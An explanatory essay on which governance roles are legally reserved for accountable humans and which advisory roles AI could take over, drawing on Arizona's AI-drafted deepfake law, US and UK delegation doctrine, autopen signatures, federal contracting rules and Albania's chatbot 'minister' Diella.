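# Which Governance Roles Must Stay Human and Which AI Can Take Over

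## What separates deciding from advising in government?

In government, a small number of people make binding decisions (legislators, ministers, governors, judges), and a much larger number prepare those decisions, including researchers, legal drafters, civil servants, speechwriters and lobbyists. Law and custom define who may decide in far more detail than who may advise. This difference mattered little when only people could write a briefing or a bill, but AI language models can now do a growing share of that writing. This makes it a practical question which government jobs a human must hold and which ones humans hold only because nothing else could do them.

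### One bill, from idea to signature

A chatbot wrote part of Arizona's House Bill 2394, which became law in 2024, and the bill's sponsor later said so. The law lets election candidates and any other citizen of the state ask a court to rule that a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image realistic enough to fool people) does not really show them.

The idea came from Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative, but it could have come from anywhere. THOMAS's *Sources of Legislation*, a guide to Congress on an old Library of Congress website, calls the sources of ideas for bills "unlimited". The Utah Legislature's *How Ideas Become Bills, Then Law* names constituents, government agencies, interest groups, lobbyists and the governor as sources. Neither guide sets conditions on who or what first thinks of a bill.

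By custom, a particular person usually does the research and drafting for a bill. In Utah, a staff attorney reviews the existing law, researches the issue and puts the bill into proper form. But nobody insisted on a human drafter for all of Kolodin's deepfake bill. He told NBC News that he was struggling to define a deepfake, so he asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to write the definition, according to The Hill's *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law*. That definition settles which recordings a person can sue over. Several human lawyers then reviewed the wording, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024). Kolodin thought the chatbot's part was probably among the least amended in the bill. He also saw little difference from the usual practice, in which most lawmakers leave the drafting to legislative counsel.

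Lobbying can happen at any point. Advocacy groups give legislators proposals and then press for action on them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals* describes for Congress. In NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), legal experts pointed out that lawmakers sometimes adopt a lobbyist's text wholesale. A lobbying letter needs a sender whom the legislator has some reason to hear out, though the sender need not have written it. The legislator's reason is often the sender's standing, meaning a recognised claim to speak for themselves or for an identifiable group.

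The committee briefing on HB 2394 was the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2394*, dated 29 February 2024. It is marked "Prepared by Senate Research" and gives three sets of initials but no names. It misnumbers President Biden's October 2023 order on AI as 13960, the number of a Trump order from 2020, instead of 14110. On 4 March the committee approved the bill by five votes to two. The vote would have been just as valid if an AI system had written the sheet, whether or not it made the same mistake.

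Legislators have to deliver their speeches in person, but few listeners expect them to have written every word.

The Arizona House of Representatives' staff summary, *HB 2394*, records votes of 55 to 0 in the House, 29 to 0 in the Senate, and 57 to 0 when the House passed the final version. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the bill on 21 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *AZ HB2394* (2024). By law, only members of each chamber could cast those votes, and only the governor could sign the bill. Hobbs did not know when she signed that a chatbot had written part of it, and Kolodin had wanted that to be a surprise.

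In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He put the text to his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* reports that they approved it unanimously, the mayor signed it, and ChatGPT also wrote the press release. Rosário said in an Associated Press report carried by The Independent that the proposal would not even have reached a vote if he had disclosed who wrote it. That is one politician's guess about his colleagues, but if he was right, they expected a person to write the draft, and their expectation had no effect only because he hid the source.

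### What the protected steps have in common

The vote and the signature differ from the other steps because they turn a text into law, and particular people then have to answer for it. They needed a person even though they were easier than steps such as defining a deepfake.

Legitimacy is the quality that makes people accept a decision as binding even when they dislike it. A legitimacy norm is a legal rule or shared expectation about who may rightly make a public decision. Accountability concerns what happens to that person afterwards. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Hobbs is accountable to Arizona's voters in this sense. ChatGPT can produce a fluent justification of its definition on request,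 but it holds no office from which it could be removed.

An accountable decision-maker is a person whose vote, order or signature makes a public decision binding and who can be questioned or removed for it. An adviser is anyone who informs, drafts or argues for the decision without the power to make it, including staff attorneys, Senate researchers, lobbyists and campaigners. Advisers can lose their jobs too, but they answer to an employer or a client, and the public rarely learns their names.

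A protected role is one that a legitimacy norm reserves for a human even if AI could do its tasks. An exposed role has no such norm, so only AI's limits, its cost, people's trust and rules made for other reasons keep humans there. Task exposure is a separate term from labour economics for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone would allow it. A legislator spends much of the day reading and writing, so the job can have high task exposure and still be protected.

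An intermediate demand, the authorship requirement, is a rule or expectation that a human must make a decision their own, even if someone else wrote the text. Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor, came close to this position when KJZZ asked him about HB 2394. In his view, the ethics depend on the user's intent and whether the user takes responsibility.

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to add such a requirement to the state constitution. Her amendment, which she planned to introduce in December 2026, would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and would invalidate any law in which it had done so. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. NPR reported that Krell did not explain how anyone would prove that a replacement had occurred, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington,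 said that rules against using AI need to be precise about what they forbid and to whom. A test for replacement seems hard to devise. HB 2394, for example, contained a chatbot's definition that lawyers had checked and 57 representatives had voted for. Whether those representatives exercised their own judgment about the definition depends on how carefully they read it, which a roll call does not record.

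Some people object to a leader's use of AI even when he has clearly made up his own mind. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies should be able to attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians replied that AI-generated answers should not guide government decisions.

### Weber's official and Weber's politician

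The idea that deciding and serving call for different people is much older than AI. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) described the official and the politician as near opposites. Officials administer without taking sides. They may object to an order they think wrong, but if their superior insists, they must carry it out as though they agreed with it. Weber thought the whole apparatus would fall apart without that discipline. The politician takes a stand and fights, and bears an "exclusive personal responsibility" that he cannot pass to anyone else. Because Weber thought the two roles required different virtues, he expected officials of high moral standing to make poor, politically irresponsible politicians.

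This is a reason to keep the politician human, if only a person can bear responsibility, but a much weaker reason to keep the official human. An official who carries out instructions faithfully, whatever their own convictions, does roughly what people want from a machine. The exception is the right to object before carrying them out, which matters only if the official has independent judgement and is willing to use it.

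Weber's distinction differs slightly from the modern one between deciding and advising, though. His official carries out a decision after a politician has made it, whereas an adviser helps shape the decision beforehand. Civil servants do both jobs, and lobbyists advise legislators without taking orders from them. Using Weber to argue that advisers are replaceable therefore extends his argument beyond the officials he described.

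Weber also did not believe that the person with the title necessarily had the power. He wrote that power in the mass parties of his day lay with those who "handle the work continuously", and he called most members of the British Parliament well-disciplined yes-men. He described the American party boss as keeping silent in public and suggesting to the speakers what they should say. The boss had no formal authority, which is the legal power to decide, but he had a great deal of real influence, which is the power to shape what is decided.

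Weber distinguished between people who obey out of tradition, out of devotion to an exceptional leader, and out of belief in the validity of legal rules. The authority of modern officials rests mainly on legal rules, which legislatures can rewrite, so a role reserved for humans might last only until the law changes.

### The claim about AI

*How not to lose your job to AI*, a 2025 article by Benjamin Todd for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies a similar distinction to the job market. Todd suggests, in what he labels speculation, that civil service posts built around research briefs, advice and administration might shrink, while the number of senior staff and political posts whose holders use AI might grow. He also writes that people "will want decision makers to be real people", which is part of why he recommends learning how to get things done in government. He treats this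 claim about what people will want as fairly obvious and gives no data for it.

A stronger version of the claim concerns a future in which AI outperforms humans at all mental and physical work. On this argument, people would still be unwilling to give AI the final say as a legislator, judge, military commander, financial regulator or government official. They would distrust it, worry about how it behaves in unusual cases, and feel that humans best represent other humans. This resistance would weaken as AI systems built up a record of good decisions, but much more slowly than in the rest of the labour market, and society might decide to keep humans in some of these posts permanently.

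This scheme puts Washington lobbyists in a different group, with nannies, sports coaches and hospice carers. Face-to-face contact protects them, through eye contact, physical presence and the discomfort people would feel with a robot in the room. This protection doesn't depend on anyone believing that it would be *wrong* for a machine to lobby. On the definitions above, lobbyists therefore have an exposed role, sheltered by personal trust and the cost of robots.

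Todd is less sure that the protection will hold than his main text suggests. In a footnote, he imagines an AI judge that rules almost instantly and at almost no cost, and whose rulings have proved more impartial and accurate than a human's. Keeping a human judge would then make justice slower, more expensive and worse, and he thinks society might not accept this. The drawbacks of requiring human decision-makers grow as AI gets better at deciding.

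### A norm, or a machine that is not good enough yet

Todd's footnote depends on separating two reasons for keeping a human in a job, which people often give together. They may refuse a machine however well it performs, or they may think it performs badly. The second reason is a poor basis for long-term plans because AI is improving. Todd put the limit of AI in 2025 at software tasks of about an hour, and newer models have gone well past that.

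His list of reasons for wanting a "person-in-the-loop" mixes the two. Legal liability and a plain preference for dealing with humans could still apply if AI were flawless, but experts would no longer be needed to catch its mistakes. Professional lobbying and institutional inertia fit neither description, since they can keep people in jobs that nobody thinks it wrong to automate. The list gives government jobs as an example of inertia, which is much weaker protection against automation than legitimacy.

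Forecasts of AI progress often deliberately leave out norms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers, 774 of whom estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." The estimates therefore don't predict when, or whether, a legislature would admit a machine.

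Simon Friis and James Riley tried to measure the two kinds of resistance separately in a 2025 working paper, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of jobs drawn from 940 occupations. Each participant rated the jobs twice, first with AI as it then was and then assuming it did the work better than a human and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, so for more than a quarter of occupations the objection had been about performance. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits, and found it concentrated in a small set of jobs such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

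That is good evidence that people make this distinction, at least when asked about hypothetical machines. It is weaker evidence for the claim about government. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's examples of jobs off-limits to AI on principle come mostly from care and religion, and don't include legislators. Fraud examining is among the jobs where people object morally to AI even when it is capable, and that work looks much more like an analyst's than a minister's.

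The claim about AI in government can therefore fail in two places. First, the split between deciding and advising is real only if people would insist on a human decider even when a machine would decide better, but would accept a machine as an adviser. The reactions in Seoul and Rosário's reading of his colleagues in Porto Alegre already cast some doubt on whether people would accept a machine adviser. Second, the roles reserved for humans may not be where lasting value lies. Todd argues that when machines take over most of a process, the remaining human steps become the bottleneck and gain value. For a public office, that holds only if the officeholder still has a real choice to make. HB 2394 could not become law in the ordinary way without Hobbs's signature, but she had no part in choosing its definition of a deepfake and did not know that a machine had written it.

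## Which acts does the law reserve for a named human?

No legal rule stopped Governor Hobbs from signing a chatbot's definition into force. A requirement that a human decide can mean that a person must hold the post, that this person must perform the official act themselves, or that they must also write the text or work out the reasoning behind it. The table below shows which of these three requirements apply to each of seven roles, mostly under American and British law.

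| Role | Must a person hold the post? | Must that person perform the act? | Must they have composed or reasoned it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator (US Congress) | Yes, under the Constitution | Yes, though the House let members vote for absent colleagues from 2020 to 2023 | No |
| Head of government (US president) | Yes, under the Constitution | The president must decide, but someone else may affix the signature | No |
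| Minister (UK) | Yes, mostly by convention | Usually not, because an official can decide in the minister's name | No, but a minister who decides personally has to consider the case |
| Treaty signatory | Yes | Yes, but a state can authorise almost anyone to sign | No |
| Senior official with delegated powers (US) | Yes, for anyone with "significant authority" | Often not, because subordinates can act, but contractors cannot | Sometimes they must consider the evidence, but they need not write the text |
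| Analyst | No | No | No, apart from a few documents that contractors may not draft |
| Lobbyist | No | No | No |

### Holding the post

The US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25, to have been citizens for at least seven years and to live in the state that elects them. Senators must be at least 30 and have been citizens for nine years, and the president must be a natural-born citizen. Each of these clauses begins "No Person". That word alone might not exclude an AI system, since American law treats companies as persons for many purposes, but the other requirements do, because an AI system has no citizenship or home state. Changing them would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, so this protection is the hardest in the table to change.

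Elsewhere, the requirement rests on an unwritten assumption. Britain's prime minister holds the job largely by convention, and convention also requires ministers to sit in Parliament. Courts have seldom had to consider a non-human officeholder. One exception is an Albanian ruling on an AI "minister".

AI could take over the roles of analysts and lobbyists. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to contact officials, but the definition only determines who has to register and report. Read literally, it would not cover software that contacts officials.

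### Signing for a country

A treaty binds a whole country, so other governments need to know that the person signing it has the right to sign. Under Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), "a person" represents a state if they produce "full powers", or if the states involved evidently meant to do without them. Article 2 defines full powers as a document in which a state's competent authority designates a person or persons to represent it, for example in negotiating a treaty or consenting to be bound by it.

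Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need a document granting them full powers. Ambassadors have a narrower exemption under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. They can adopt the text of a treaty between their own country and their host country without full powers, but their post alone doesn't authorize them to bind their country to it.

The convention therefore requires a human signatory but hardly restricts which human. A government can send a junior diplomat if it supplies a document authorizing them to sign. If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it. Two later articles let a state disown its consent if the other side bribed its representative or threatened them into signing, which makes little sense unless the representative is human. None of these articles restricts who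 may draft the treaty.

### Deciding through someone else

Members of Congress can rarely send a substitute. The House of Representatives has allowed proxy voting on the floor only from May 2020 to January 2023, because of the pandemic. An absent member had to name another member as proxy in a letter to the clerk and give exact instructions for each vote, which the proxy had to follow. No member could cast votes on behalf of more than ten colleagues. Texas later challenged a spending law that the House had passed using proxy votes, arguing that too few members were physically present, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2025.

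British ministers can leave the decision itself to officials. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer challenged a civil servant's wartime order to take over its factory, arguing that the minister responsible had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied in the Court of Appeal that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one in person. He held that in law "the decision of such an official is, of course, the decision of the minister". The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for choosing the official if that person was too junior for the job.

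Under the Carltona principle, a minister remains the accountable decision-maker even when someone else makes the decision, and may learn of it only when somebody complains.

Courts occasionally find that Parliament required a minister to act personally. In 1973 a junior minister ordered the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape, and a court convicted him for it. The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions in 2020 because the legislation had required the Secretary of State, the senior minister, to consider the case personally. One of the court's reasons was that the legislation treated making an order and signing it as separate acts, and allowed junior ministers only to sign. In 2023 Parliament passed a law that treated orders like this one as valid.

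### Officers and employees

American law divides federal staff into officers and employees. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint every officer, and the most senior officers also need the Senate's consent. Employees can get their jobs in any way Congress allows.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) supplied the test for who is a federal officer. Congress had created a Federal Election Commission with six voting members and let its own leaders choose four of them. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer, so the members Congress had picked could not write binding rules or bring enforcement cases. They could still gather information and investigate, as congressional committee staff might. This distinction is very close to the one between deciding and advising.

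Later cases changed who counts as an officer. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), a judge employed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had fined the investment adviser Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer because he held a continuing post and had real discretion in taking testimony and ruling on evidence, even though the commissioners could review anything he decided. The Court thus rejected the government's argument, made in an earlier case, that officials without the final word were mere employees. The commissioners should have appointed the judge themselves, but the agency's staff had chosen him, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before somebody else. The Court declined to define "significant authority" more precisely.

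The officer test also covers some people whose work feeds into another person's decision, if they control how facts enter the record. The test was not designed to exclude machines, but the Constitution also requires officers to swear an oath. If an agency let an AI system run hearings like Lucia's, the losing side could argue that no lawfully appointed officer had heard the case.

### The autopen

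The US Constitution provides that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". Government lawyers had to work out which part of signing belongs to the president alone, because an autopen, a machine that holds a real pen, can reproduce a person's signature. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005) gives the Justice Department's view that the president must decide to approve the bill but may then direct a subordinate to affix the signature, for example by autopen.

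The argument was mostly historical. English law had long allowed people to sign through others by the time the Constitution's drafters wrote "sign". The opinion cited a 1632 case in which one seal, applied with the consent of several forest officials, counted as the seal of each. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a man could orally authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name. A person can therefore affirm a document without marking it personally. Under the opinion, however, the president may not delegate the decision to approve the bill.

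The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* describes Barack Obama's plan to rely on this reasoning when a bill needed his signature while he was abroad. *In sum, the President’s use of the auto-pen* (Blackman, 2011) points to an article arguing that a signature made outside the president's presence is unconstitutional, whether a machine or another person makes it. But by the Office of Legal Counsel's account, the old cases accepted a signature by another hand if the signatory either had authorised it or was present when it was made, so presence was not required.

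The question became a political fight in March 2025, when President Donald Trump declared void some of the pardons his predecessor, Joe Biden, had granted. JURIST's *US President Trump claims Biden’s pardons void due to autopen signatures* quotes Trump's post. He objected that Biden had not signed the pardons, but he gave more weight to his claim that Biden knew nothing about them and that nobody had explained them to Biden or obtained his approval.

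The complaint about the signature is weak. Legal experts told Sherman and Jacobson (2025), in *Are Biden pardons ‘void’ because he used an autopen?*, that the Constitution does not require a president to sign pardons by hand, and a Solicitor General's memo from 1929 supports them. The charge that Biden did not know would matter a great deal if true, because the 2005 opinion depends on the president having made the decision, but the evidence for it is thin. The New York Sun's *Trump Declares All Biden Documents Signed With Autopen To Be Null* (2025) reports that Biden and his former staff maintain that nobody used the autopen without his direct authorisation, and that a House of Representatives report produced no direct evidence that anyone had.

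A better question is how much Biden himself decided. He told The New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every decision, but he and his aides also confirmed that, for large groups of prisoners, he had approved the criteria and not each name. In August 2026, *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reported on internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of Biden's clemency grants, which had bypassed the usual vetting by the Office of the Pardon Attorney. If officials had to work out what a grant meant, Biden had left part of the decision to them.

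Trump later extended his declaration to every document Biden had signed by autopen. He can reverse a predecessor's executive orders, but Jacobson (2025) concluded in *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons* that he cannot void pardons by himself. A federal court held in 1869 that "when a pardon is complete, there is no power to revoke it". To test that rule, as PolitiFact explains, the authorities would have to rearrest or prosecute someone Biden had pardoned, and the defendant could then rely on the pardon in court.

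Reports conflict on whether the criminal investigation into the matter has ended. It examined whether aides had used the device without Biden's full knowledge or authorisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026). The Examiner was one of several outlets to report in March 2026 that the investigation was over. A source in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* said prosecutors had never found a legal basis for a case. But sources in Fox News' *Former DOJ official warns ‘very disturbing things’ happened around Biden’s autopen pardons* said the office of Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, was still looking into it, and Pirro declined to comment on "ongoing investigations". CNN (2026) reported little recent activity but said the department was still interested.

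Trump complained mainly that nobody had explained the documents to Biden, and he did not object that Biden hadn't written them.

### Work that agencies may not contract out

American rules on which tasks federal agencies may give to private contractors are the closest precedent for giving tasks to machines. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions". A 1998 statute defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice.

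Some work falls into a middle category. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy told agencies to manage work "closely associated" with the reserved functions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. The letter also covered "critical functions", some of which agencies might need to keep in-house.

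The regulation as codified in March 2026, *7.503 Policy* (2026), lists twenty reserved functions, including commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and choosing whom the government employs. A second list covers work that contractors may generally do, and the two lists often divide a single task between officials and contractors. A contractor can help prepare the reply to a difficult freedom-of-information request, but an official has to approve it. Contractors can evaluate bids, but officials award the contracts. Only officials can determine agency policy, though contractors can supply the analyses and strategy options behind it, help develop regulations and advise officials on what existing regulations mean.

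The two halves differ mostly in how much discretion they involve. An agency can let a contractor buy supplies within a set price range, or check routine invoices, because these tasks leave the contractor little to decide.

For each services contract, an agency official must also certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The assessment should focus on how much the arrangement limits officials' discretion, their responsibility for decisions or their accountability. I don't think a list of reserved acts is enough here, because an agency could keep every approval in official hands and still do badly on this test if its officials approved whatever the contractor sent them. The same would be true if they approved whatever a language model drafted.

 

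The Trump administration rewrote this part of the regulation in 2025, and Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44* dates the new text to 15 August. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that virtually all agencies then adopted the new text through "class deviations", which are authorised departures from the codified text, before formal rulemaking began. Pentagon contracting officers have had to use it since 1 February 2026 under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*. The codified version of March 2026 was therefore already out of use in much of the government.

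The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps all twenty reserved entries. The line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *PART 7* (2025) shows mainly plainer wording, but one deletion bears on who may write the law. The old text gave "determining the content and application of regulations" as an example of determining agency policy, and the new one mentions only their application. This removes the plainest statement that contractors may not decide what a regulation contains, but it does not let them do so, because determining policy is still reserved and the list is still open-ended.

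In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, sought comments on a proposed rule that would make this part of the rewrite permanent. The rule would move the reserved functions to Part 37, which covers service contracts. Wiley reported that most observers expected final rules before the end of the year.

Both versions reserve some drafting as well as decision-making. Contractors may not draft testimony to Congress, replies to letters from its members, or an agency's responses to its inspector general and other federal auditors. A contractor can help develop a regulation but cannot draft the agency's letter to a senator about it. These documents are probably reserved because an agency uses them to account for itself. They provide the explanation that Bovens's actor owes to a forum, and Congress has reason to want that explanation from government employees.

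Even here, the rule does not clearly exclude AI. It separates federal employees from contractors, and an employee who asked a chatbot for a first draft of testimony would still, on an ordinary reading, be the person drafting it. It is much less clear whether the company that supplied the chatbot would have performed a reserved function.

### Who did the thinking

So far the law has mostly reserved the act of deciding for humans and has not restricted who drafts the text. Judges are a hard test of this because people expect a judge's reasons to be the judge's own. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a Canadian trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment almost word for word from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of the practice but refused to overturn the judgment on that ground, because copying alone did not prove that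 the judge had failed to consider the issues.

American law has also imposed an authorship requirement on officials, obliging them to put their own minds to the issues. *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that fixed the fees agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court accepted that assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but whoever made the order had to consider it personally: "The one who decides must hear." By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, lawyers had questioned the secretary under oath about how he reached his decision. The Court held that they should not have done so, because judges should not probe an official's mental processes. Outsiders can therefore rarely enforce an official's duty to consider the evidence personally, and Krell's proposed amendment in California would face much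 the same difficulty.

Courts find it easier to examine what an official was told. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister had approved an Aboriginal land claim on the basis of a departmental briefing that left out a mining company's information about where its uranium deposit actually was. The High Court of Australia held that the minister had to take that information into account, even though he had not known of it, and the decision was set aside. If an AI system's briefing left out an equally important fact, a decision based on it would be open to the same challenge. Ministers subject to this kind of review therefore have a legal reason to care whether their briefings are accurate. Legislators face no comparable risk, because courts do not strike down statutes over a poor committee briefing.

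Requiring a human to make a decision does not always protect the person it affects. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum, and he paid it. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The tax office could still pursue him for the interest.

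Legislatures can dispense with that mental process. German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017 if a legal provision authorises them and the official would have had no discretion. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 goes further. It lets a computer make benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, as long as an official is responsible for operating the computer. The Act does not limit this to cases without discretion, so on its wording a computer could also decide claims that require judgement.

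## What happened when an AI was given a public office?

Germany and Britain have let computers make official decisions without giving them a title. Albania did roughly the opposite in September 2025, when its prime minister presented a chatbot called Diella as a government minister. A year later, the country's Constitutional Court ruled that Diella was not legally a minister.

### A minister by decree

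Diella began as a virtual assistant for Albania's online public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Its avatar was a woman in traditional costume, and its job was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025).

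Rama promised tenders free of corruption. That mattered because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and because, as Tirana Times noted, several former ministers were in prison or on trial. Unlike an official, software can't take a bribe or favour a cousin's firm, although the people who build and configure it can.

The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the publicity did. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree on 12 September and appointed the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Both decrees mentioned Diella but assigned the related duties to Rama. The wording quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, concluded within two weeks that Diella was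 not really part of the government.

On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. DW reported that the avatar appeared on the chamber's screens and delivered a speech that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. According to Fortune (2025), the opposition suspected the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how.

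### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two passages. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution or in statute, given Rama a responsibility that neither provides for, and bypassed the safeguards that apply when a minister takes office.

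The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its statement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) quotes at length, the Court began by saying that using AI cannot change the constitutional rules about who exercises public powers and who answers for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The Court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, which requires every public power to have a basis in law.

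That sounds like a victory for the opposition, but the Court then held that it had no jurisdiction to review the decrees. It considered three possible grounds in Article 131 of the constitution:

- The Court can review general rules made by public bodies. The passages on Diella affected one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures, so they were not general rules.
- It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers. The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not harm them directly, so they could not bring one.
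- It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office such as minister. Whatever the decrees called Diella, the Court found no actual officeholder to check.

The full reasons, published on 9 November, explain the last of these findings. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's description of Diella as an inanimate AI program. It is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, so it has no rights of its own. The rules on who may be a minister, and on which other posts a minister may hold, therefore do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure or assets and bears no legal responsibility for its acts. The Court called it an instrument for processing data in public tenders.

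Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers. Diella, a chatbot, would obviously fail that requirement, but the Court never applied the test because it held that there was no minister. Oddly, this meant that nobody could challenge the appointment on the grounds that Diella was ineligible.

Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees remain in force. They survived because they only require Rama to set up and run a piece of software, which he could probably have done without a decree. If Diella's output leads to an unlawful contract award, the losing bidder's complaint will be against the human authority that made the award, and that authority could not defend itself by saying a minister had approved it.

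Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional. There is a reasonable case for doing so. A presidential decree is an official statement of who governs, and this one uses the word "ministry" for something the Court says is not a ministry. A bidder who reads it could easily be misled about who decides. Striking out the words would have made the decrees accurate without changing anyone's powers.

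The ruling is also a weaker precedent than its opening principle suggests. The Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and did not need the principle to reach that result, so a later court might give the principle less weight. The case concerned a decree. If Albania's parliament passed a law letting a computer award certain contracts, much as Britain did for benefit claims, the power would have a statutory basis. The Court has not said whether that would satisfy the principle of legality or whether accountability would still require a human to make the award.

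### Diella in practice

Diella has done very little as a minister. In November 2026, 14 months after the appointment, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Albania was now ready to start building the electronic system on which Diella would work.

His description was mostly in the future tense. Diella would assemble a virtual file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from multiple offices. Officials would write technical specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids under Diella's supervision. According to the agency's summary, humans will still make the decisions.

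This is close to the American split between contractors and officials, but Diella can still have some influence on the result. If a technical specification is so narrow that only one firm meets it, the official who signs the award has little left to decide.

Rama also said that contracts negotiated directly, without a published call for bids, fell from 31% of Albanian procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. Even if the figures are right, the drop came before the AI minister existed, so it is not evidence that one reduces corruption. Rama himself attributed the drop to earlier reforms.

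Eight days after the Court published the reasons for its ruling, an article for Albania's public broadcaster still called Diella a minister (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama has also announced more AI assistants. A second procurement assistant, named Gjoni, will join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In October 2025, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), he said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning one AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. Those assistants would be advisers under any definition, and nobody has called them members of parliament.

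AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under criminal investigation over tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, into allegations of rigged bids and bribery at the agency. Anti-corruption prosecutors say that suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their complaints, according to Tirana Times. These are allegations, and they concern the agency's own contracts rather than anything Diella did. They still weaken the argument that a machine is safer than an official because nobody can bribe it, since a corrupt agency could configure the machine to suit itself.

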